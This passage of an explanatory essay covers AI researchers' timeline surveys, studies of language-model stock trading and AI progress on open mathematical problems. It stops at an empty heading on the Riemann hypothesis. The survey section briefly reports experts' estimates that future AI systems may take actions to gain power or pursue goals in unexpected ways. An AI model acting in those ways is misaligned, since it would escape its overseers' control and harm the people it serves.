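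Respondents judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the respondents, 26% put the chance that this was broadly correct at 20% or less, and another 24% put it between 21% and 40%. Half therefore thought the argument unlikely to be right, while the other half gave it at least an even chance. The 2016 median falls on the boundary between these groups, so the later papers' description of it as "about even" is also accurate.

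Most researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would be quick, but they expected human-level machines to transform invention eventually. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything two years after HLMI, and a 20% chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically by then. For thirty years after HLMI, the median chance of dramatically faster progress rose to 80%.

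### Tasks and occupations

One group of respondents expected machines to master every task in 45 years, but another expected them to take 122 years to master every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the 77-year gap. The wording or arrangement of the questions must have caused it.

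In an earlier version of the paper on the 2023 survey, which repeated both questions and found a similar gap, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggest several explanations:

- People who forecast full automation first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult examples may have pushed their dates back.
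- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question asked only when machines could do the work.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. The first seems especially plausible for research, because respondents can answer a question about "every task" without picturing a scientist at work, which they can't do when asked about AI researchers.

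A second wording effect appears throughout the series. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two questions should produce the same curve. In 2023, however, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The team weighted the two versions equally and published a date of 2047. The first version alone would have given 2040, and the second 2057.

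The dates are therefore too rough for planning around a particular year. Changes over time are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same, so any bias from the wording should affect each round similarly.

### The dispute over Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 Etzioni sent a single question to 193 fellows of the AAAI, a title the society gives to leading researchers. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. Eighty fellows replied, among them Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

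Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and presented his survey as a correction to the ones Bostrom had cited.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, a co-author of Grace's 2016 survey, objected in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of their most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival, but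 both considered superintelligence dangerous. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that his article had offered some. He didn't address the objection that none of the data was about danger.

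Dafoe and Russell were clearly right about that objection, since a date doesn't show whether someone expects a disaster. They also argued that Etzioni's results were entirely consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. Walsh was more cautious. He wrote that the results look similar if respondents took Etzioni to be asking when superintelligence would be 90% likely, but that the question was too ambiguous and its options too broad to support many conclusions. One difference is that 25% of the fellows answered "never", compared with 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents when asked about a 90% chance of HLMI. This may be entirely because superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI.

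Etzioni's survey is one of the few to bear directly on machines that out-invent people, because its definition includes scientific creativity. Three-quarters of the 80 fellows expected such a machine at some point, but only six expected it by 2041.

### From 2060 to 2042

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Another team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 but reworded the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the data isn't comparable. The 2022 respondents' forecast was 2060. AI Impacts first published it as 2059, then revised it after improving its data cleaning.

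By the autumn of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date was 2047. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the four new venues held views similar to the others', so the larger sample doesn't explain the change. The forecast for full automation shifted even more, from 2164 to 2116.

Expectations about specific tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates. Researchers had apparently become much more confident about the final goal while remaining cautious about many of the steps towards it. ChatGPT may have made general ability seem closer while giving them little information about tasks such as folding laundry.

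Mathematical research was an exception. In 2016 respondents expected machines to prove publishable theorems by 2059, but in 2023 they expected this by about 2045. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042 and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by about 2050. "AI researcher" was the only one of the four jobs whose predicted date was earlier than in 2016. Even so, when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. This may be because they understand the difficulty of their own work better than others do, or because they overestimate it.

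The latest round puts HLMI at 2042 and full automation at 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers suspect it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences the survey draws on. This underrepresentation probably makes the dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see new systems first but also have more motive to believe in them.

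Published response rates have fallen from 21% to 15% to 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, noting that surveys of this size commonly get about 10%. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would again have given a slightly earlier date. A bigger limitation is that the newest answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect what AI systems achieved in 2025 and 2026.

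Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. AGI already existed according to 22.3% of respondents, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The percentages could be quite inaccurate because the sample was small and no response rate was reported, but they suggest that researchers now disagree about whether AGI has arrived as well as about when it will.

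### The forecasters' panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people and checks how accurate their predictions were. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr calls this the best attempt its writers know of to predict AI's course. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about AGI and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

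The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are slightly later than the 2042 from AI Impacts, and they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%), so the date for an even chance would be later still. The later date is surprising because the panel answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, and its definition of AGI doesn't include physical work. The requirement to beat the top tenth of professionals may explain part of the difference. The requirement that people agree a machine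 qualifies may also contribute, because they can dispute this long after it starts doing the work.

The panel's experts also disagree widely about AI in research. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

### Danger and independence

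The surveys provide evidence in the debate over whether AI researchers shared the fears of Musk and Hawking. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be extremely bad, such as by causing human extinction, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. In December 2024, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%.

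People worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, but that doesn't explain the result. In 2023, respondents who had given the subject little or no thought put the chance at 5%, the same as the whole sample. The claim, popular in 2015, that real AI researchers weren't worried was therefore wrong for a large part of the field.

Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

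In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about independent action, listing 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait for which the median answer was below 50%. Most respondents expected systems that find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is closer to Russell's worry than to the wilful machines that Etzioni and Pinker argued against.

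### No question about trading

None of the surveys of AI researchers reports a question about whether machines would beat financial markets. Grace and colleagues name finance in their 2017 paper as a field that AI will transform, but the closest of their 32 milestones to finance is doing the work of a telephone banking operator. The 2023 survey added the task of building a website that processes payments. Walsh asked about 70 occupations but doesn't list them in his paper, so they may have included a job in finance. Even so, respondents only judged whether each job was at risk of automation within two decades, and a machine could replace a trader without earning more than the trader did.

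Poker is perhaps the closest comparison to trading, because players also try to profit from opponents whose information they can't see. The 2016 respondents expected that in under four years a machine would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker. In early 2017, a program called Libratus beat some of the world's top players. But poker, unlike markets, has fixed rules and known odds.

Forecasts for HLMI and AGI are not forecasts of when AI will beat the market. A machine that does every task better than human workers would be a better fund manager than any person, and one that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would be better than nine in ten. Neither would necessarily earn an excess return (more than a comparable investment after costs), because that requires beating the market price, not just other managers. Machine-learning researchers also have no special knowledge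 of how hard that is.

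## Has AI outsmarted financial markets?

An AI would have outsmarted the market if it earned an excess return, after all costs, for long enough to rule out luck, and if that return came from its own judgement rather than its speed or its owners' research.

The condition about judgement excludes a lot of computer trading. A program that receives a price from Chicago a few milliseconds before its rivals can make money in New York without analysing the companies involved. If physicists discover that certain shares tend to rise on Mondays and program a computer to buy them on Fridays, the computer is only carrying out their idea. In practice, the distinction between human and computer judgement is unclear, because people choose the data and the training method for every machine-learning system.

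A machine could meet these conditions without being superhuman at anything else, so they are less demanding than the scenario in the 2014 article. Superhuman systems might still meet them even if today's systems don't.

### Why prices are hard to beat

According to the *efficient-market hypothesis*, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in a 1970 review, share prices already reflect the available information. If everybody knows that a company's new phone is selling well, its shares already cost more, and buying them brings no special profit. An investor can make a special profit only by knowing something others don't or by interpreting the available information better.

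Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information when information is costly. If they did, nobody could earn back the money spent on analysts, data and computers, so investors would stop doing research and prices would no longer respond to new information. Prices should instead stay slightly inaccurate, by just enough for investors to recover the cost of their research. Investors who use AI to make research cheaper can therefore earn a profit at first. As others adopt it, prices become more accurate and the profit falls towards the new, lower cost of research.

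William Sharpe made a simpler point in 1991, using only arithmetic. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, so before costs they earn the market's return, say 8%. Active investors together hold the remaining shares in the same proportions, so as a group they must also earn 8% before costs. If active investing costs 1% a year and passive investing 0.1%, the active group earns 7% after costs and the passive group 7.9%. This is true however intelligent the active investors are. If half of the active money gained two percentage points from using an AI, the other half would have to lose two points.

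A trading model becomes less useful as rivals adopt it, unlike a program that detects cancer, which would be just as useful if every hospital had it. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $103. If few traders can interpret the news, the price might rise to only $101 at first, which leaves $2 for anyone who buys then. If many funds use the same model to read the news, they all bid at once and the price jumps to $102.95. The remaining five cents may not cover the cost of a trade. Kashyap (2019) makes the same argument in *Imitation in the Imitation Game* by adapting the Red Queen's advice to Alice: funds must process as much data as they can just to stay in business, and twice as much to make a profit.

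### How long it takes to show skill

Share prices move so much at random that even a good investor can lose money for years. The usual test of skill starts with the *Sharpe ratio*, the average annual excess return divided by its volatility (how much it typically varies from year to year). A fund that beats its benchmark by an average of four percentage points a year, with a volatility of eight points, has a ratio of 0.5.

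Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, so after *T* years the uncertainty about the average is the volatility divided by √*T*. Dividing the average by this uncertainty gives the *t-statistic*:

*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √*T*

By convention, researchers want *t* to be at least 2, which a fund with no skill would reach by luck roughly one time in 40.

| Sharpe ratio | Time needed to reach *t* = 2 |
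|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |
| 10 | 2 weeks |

A two-week contest could therefore detect only an almost unbelievable level of skill. Adding contestants makes the problem worse, because it becomes more likely that at least one does well by luck. If 21 models with no skill competed and their results were independent, the chance that at least one reached *t* = 2 would be about 38%.

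Many published Sharpe ratios subtract only the return on cash, not the return on a comparable investment. For a fund that just holds shares, this counts gains from a general rise in the market as skill.

### Computer trading in 2014

When Hawking and his co-authors wrote their article, computers already did much of the trading on financial markets, but most followed rules that people had written. Machine learning mainly interested hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions. Global Trading names D. E. Shaw, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, which managed $23 billion and analysed data ranging from company earnings to weather reports.

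Some of these systems resembled later work with language models. In the mid-2000s the academics Robert Schumaker and Hsinchun Chen developed a program that learned from financial news and minute-by-minute prices. It bought or bet against every share that it expected to move by more than 1% in the next 20 minutes. Rebellion Research, a small American firm, had run a fund with machine learning since 2007. Its chief executive, Alexander Fleiss, said that the system had given early warning of the Greek debt crisis, though this was a single success that the firm chose to mention. He also said that his team had spent two years refining the system because it had picked up so much noise. Bradley Wood, a partner at the consultancy GreySpark, expected the industry to change gradually, and more through advanced mathematics than through AI.

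Automated trading could already cause trouble. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Official investigators found that a large investor had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. A later study by Kirilenko and co-authors, which Kashyap cites, found that high-speed traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of other participants. The selling program followed an instruction that worked badly when many other programs were reacting to it,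 and none of the programs had outsmarted the market.

### Reading the news

Language models provided a new kind of evidence because these general-purpose systems could interpret company news without any training in finance. The first results were mixed. *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023) found that ChatGPT struggled to outperform logistic regression, a standard statistical method, at predicting share movements from past prices and tweets.

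Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had more success by relying only on news headlines. They think poor results with numerical data are unsurprising, since ChatGPT is better with text. Their study, which they have since extended, worked as follows:

1. They collected headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024.
2. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.
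3. They simulated a strategy that bought shares with good news and *sold short* those with bad news, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.
4. They updated the positions every day.

GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the market's initial reaction about 90% of the time, but nobody could have profited from this because the price had already moved before a trade was possible. The potential profit came from a slower drift, as prices tended to keep moving in the same direction over the next day or two. GPT-4 predicted the direction of this drift only 58% of the time, but across many companies that was enough for an average gain of 0.34% a day before costs.

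The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 2.97 over about two years and eight months, which gives a *t*-statistic of nearly 5. Because the strategy bought some shares and sold others, it had little exposure to overall market movements. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the pattern.

Trading costs are a more serious problem. The strategy's daily turnover was about 190% of the portfolio's value. If buying and reselling a share cost 0.1%, trading would have taken about 0.19% a day, more than half of the gain. At 0.2%, it would have taken about 0.38% a day, and the strategy would have lost money. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs could exploit the pattern. They also tried replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day, but at a cost of 0.1%, this raised the Sharpe ratio only from 1.29 to 1.34.

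The effect was also much stronger for small companies. For overnight news, the difference between a bad and a good rating predicted a later price difference of about 0.17 percentage points for larger companies and almost one point for the smallest. Small companies' shares are usually expensive to trade in large amounts because a big order moves the price. This makes mispricing harder to exploit, so Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that it should last longer.

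The profits also fell over time. The *t* values in the table come from applying the formula above to each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Approximate *t* |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 3.3 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 2.3 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 0.8 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang treat this decline as suggestive evidence that prices became more accurate as investors adopted language models, though the figures for each period are uncertain and other market changes could explain part of it. The best results also call for caution because they come from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when no trader could have used it. By 2024, when GPT-4 was widely available, the remaining profit was too small to distinguish from luck.

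Better models interpreted the news better. Strategies based on early language models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 lost money, while one based on GPT-3.5 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66. A model from 2026 would probably interpret headlines better than GPT-4 did, but its users would compete with other funds using it. The study's data end too early to show which effect has been stronger since.

*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) makes the broader claim that ChatGPT's reading of the news helps predict the stock market as a whole. This is harder to establish because trading the whole market involves only one bet a day, compared with many when trading thousands of companies. The paper also acknowledges that recent research has cast doubt on whether the market is predictable, because known predictors have performed worse over time.

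### How a model can appear to foresee

Lopez-Lira and Tang began their test in October 2021 because the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended that September. Researchers traditionally test a trading strategy with a *backtest*, which applies it to past prices to see what it would have earned. A backtest of a language model can be worthless because the model's training data may describe what happened next. ThinkAdvisor (2026) gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model can "predict" the recovery from the pandemic crash because its training data include many accounts of both. Researchers call this error *look-ahead bias*.

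The bias can arise even if the model doesn't recall a particular date. A model trained on recent text will associate Nvidia with enormous success, which could make it favour Nvidia's shares in a simulation set in 2015. Some researchers hide company names and dates, but a description of a company's products may still identify it. Testing only on events after the training data end is safer, but it leaves a short test period for any new model.

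*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists leaked data and the *illiquidity premium* among the pitfalls that research on the subject often understates. The illiquidity premium is the extra return that investors earn for holding shares that are hard to sell. A model that picks many small companies may appear to forecast well when its extra returns come only from this premium, which compensates investors for a risk that the test didn't measure.

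### Twenty years of backtests

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tried to find out how much of language models' reported success came from flattering tests. They noted that one well-known trading system had a published test of three companies over three months, and another a test of five over six months. They built a testing framework called FINSABER to correct several biases:

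- *Survivorship bias* comes from testing only companies that still exist, which leaves out the bankruptcies. FINSABER includes companies that have since left the stock market.
- Look-ahead bias can also come from choosing famous winners like Tesla and Amazon. FINSABER chooses shares using only information from before each test period.
- *Data-snooping bias* comes from trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. FINSABER tests every strategy on many shares and periods between 2004 and 2024.

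Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft shares over six months. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla with their system, which uses a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Li and colleagues got a gain of 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Both results still looked good, since Tesla's shares had fallen by 20%, but on Microsoft both versions did worse than holding the shares.

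The broader test produced a clearer result. The table compares Sharpe ratios for holding the chosen shares, for ARIMA (a statistical method that predates language models and extrapolates from past prices), and for FinAgent, the better of the two language-model systems.

| How the shares were chosen | Buy and hold | ARIMA | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Recent strong performance | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
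| Low volatility | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The systems were too cautious in good years and took too much risk in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. FinMem also traded far too often, and its commission burden was five to nine times FinAgent's.

Li and colleagues also measured *alpha*, the part of a return that general market movements don't explain, and found no statistically significant alpha for either system. FinAgent's alpha for one group of shares was 6.6% a year, which would be excellent if it came from skill, but the results varied so much that it could easily have been luck. The lack of a significant result doesn't prove that FinAgent had no alpha. The stronger evidence against the systems is that buying and holding did significantly better than both of them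 on the broader set of shares.

The researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-4o had seen some of the test period's history in its training data. Such leaks should have helped the language models, which makes their poor results more convincing. The test is less informative about language models in general because it covers two systems built on models from 2024, and both traded one company at a time instead of managing a whole portfolio. The results also don't contradict those of Lopez-Lira and Tang, who gave GPT-4 a narrower task that suits it better.

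### An AI analyst sent back to 1990

The most impressive numbers come from a simulation that didn't rely on a language model to pick shares. Ed deHaan and Suzie Noh of Stanford, with two co-authors, built an "AI analyst" and measured how much it could have improved the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, describes the method in an article for Stanford's business school:

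1. The researchers trained the system on market data from 1980 to 1990, so that it learned how 170 public variables were related to later share performance.
2. Each quarter it ranked shares into ten groups by expected return.
3. It replaced some of a fund's less promising shares with similar but more promising ones, while keeping features such as the fund's level of risk.
4. It sold particularly bad holdings and put the money into an index fund.
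5. At the end of the quarter the researchers recorded the result and reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings.

The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes added another $17.1 million, and its version of the portfolio did better than 93% of managers over the lifetimes of their funds. DeHaan's team found the result so surprising that they spent a year looking for mistakes.

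The system was a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts shares by a series of yes-or-no questions. It mostly used simple variables, such as a company's size and how much money changed hands in its shares, but found complicated patterns in how they combined. Any fund could have obtained these data, and Walsh reports that a firm could have done the same analysis before AI by hiring enough quantitative analysts. The simulation is therefore good evidence that people were missing profits they could have made, which is what the researchers wanted to measure.

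The study is much weaker evidence that an AI could beat the market now. DeHaan told Fortune that it was a thought experiment in which no other fund had the technology (McKenna, 2025, *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager*). "As soon as everybody starts using it," he said, "the game changes." Noh made the same point to Walsh. The researchers also designed the system with three decades of hindsight about which methods work. Random forests only became a standard tool after 2001, so no real manager could have used one for the first third of the simulation.

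McKenna reports that when the researchers let the AI choose the whole portfolio, it put an average of 42% into index funds. Many of the gains came from replacing the managers' worst holdings with the market average, which makes the AI's picks look less impressive. An investor could have followed part of this advice without AI by buying an index fund.

### Live contests

A live contest removes the problem of hindsight, since nobody knows tomorrow's prices. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 runs. In the first season, in autumn 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies under the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

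| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a slightly higher loss for GPT-5, 63%, and a contest length of just over two weeks. Losses this large suggest that several models took reckless risks, whatever their ability to predict prices. But two weeks is far too short to tell whether Qwen was skilful or a rising price happened to suit its bets.

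According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, a newer version of Grok won the next season, in December 2025, with an average gain of 12% over two weeks, and made money in all four competitions. A gain of 12% every two weeks would multiply an investment by 19 in a year, so the result can't represent what Grok would earn over a longer period. The four competitions also ran during the same two weeks, so they are much weaker evidence than competitions in four separate two-week periods would be.

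*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) was a longer and more careful test. It gave 21 models current prices and news for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. Each day, each model divided a simulated portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large American companies. It also managed a second portfolio on Polymarket, a website where people bet on questions such as whether the United States would enter a recession.

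All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. The best, GPT-4.1, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 days, this gives a *t*-statistic of only about 1.2, and that is the best of 21 results. The ratio also compares the models with cash instead of a stock index, so a rise in the market would have helped all of them. The formulas for updating the portfolios don't subtract trading costs.

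On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, including GPT-4.1, which lost 34%. Across all the models, doing well on Polymarket had almost no connection with doing well in shares. Models that people rated more highly as chatbots didn't earn more from shares either. Yu and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't carry over to trading, which may be true, but random results would look much the same.

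They did try to rule out pure guessing by checking what would have happened if each decision had taken effect several days late. If the models were responding usefully to the news, delay should have reduced their profits. Delay reduced profits on Polymarket by about two percentage points. But a two-day delay slightly increased returns on shares, which is hard to reconcile with the models picking shares well.

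All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the much more capable models of 2026 trade better. In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing Alpha Arena's second full season, according to ThinkAdvisor. ThinkAdvisor also suggests that AI trading contests tend to be short because the models mostly lose money, and notes that many organisers use the contests to promote other products.

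A longer contest would also be difficult, because AI companies now replace their leading models within months. An AI with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be a very good result, would have to trade for four years before anyone could be confident that it had beaten the market, and by then its rivals would have been using better models for years. Researchers could track a fund that keeps upgrading its models, but they would then have to work out how much of its success was due to the people running it.

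### Funds that use machine learning

Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, has the best long-term record in computer-driven investing. In his 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Luck can't plausibly explain three decades of such returns, so Medallion is strong evidence against the idea that nobody can beat the market.

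Medallion's record is weaker evidence that AI has outsmarted financial markets. Renaissance employs many mathematicians and scientists, who search for patterns and design the trading system. Outsiders can't tell how much of the profit comes from their ideas and how much from what the machines learn. Medallion also earned much of its money before the rise of deep learning. The firm limits the fund's size and has long reserved it almost entirely for employees, because larger trades would move prices against it. This is a practical objection to the fear, raised in the *Superintelligence* reading group, that an AI could make trillions of dollars by trading, since a method that is extremely profitable with $10 billion can be useless with $1 trillion.

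AI's effect on the wider market may be easier to observe than the profits of secretive funds. *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) found that mutual funds which adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. As a result, share prices become a better guide to the next earnings report but a worse guide to long-run performance. On Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, this should make short-term predictions less profitable and leave more to gain from long-term ones, which investors must wait years to verify.

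## Has AI out-invented human researchers?

Research has no overall measure of performance like the Sharpe ratio in finance, and the 2014 article set no measure of success. It is easier to judge the parts of research separately: choosing a question, solving it, checking the answer and, in most sciences, running experiments. By November 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. There is much less evidence that they can choose good questions or do experimental science.

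### Solving problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch introduced the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and then went on to answer the last problem that no AI had solved. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect system would have scored 58%, so the errors explain little of the rise.

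Open problems are a better test of invention than FrontierMath problems because nobody knows the answers yet, not even the people who posed them. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Epoch tried a pre-release version of Astra on 68 of them. On a fixed budget, it solved only 2 (3%), but each solution to an open problem adds to mathematics, which even a perfect FrontierMath score would not do.

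AI companies have achieved more when they chose the problem and set their own budget. Smithsonian magazine mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946. Then, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each solution.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed and has a density of 1, the main equation is:

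*f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Clay accepts either a proof that this never happens or an example in which it does, and the example may include a smooth outside force.

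Anyone can write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will usually become infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, terms on the right side of the equation must cancel exactly even as they grow without limit. OpenAI's example is a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

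OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a large group of AI *agents* found it. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a programming environment, without a person directing each step. The work went as follows:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems.
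2. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to find a singularity.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids with no viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
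5. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof some 88 hours after the first agents started.

One of OpenAI's researchers estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Quanta also reports that the agents relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth enough to meet Clay's conditions. The agents overcame this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

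Another dispute over credit is harder to resolve. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had kept drafts in OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on them. The company first said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had excluded any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Outsiders can't check this because they can't inspect the training data. The two teams did prove different results about fluids without viscosity, since Buckmaster and Alpöge's example needs an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't.

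### The Riemann hypothesis

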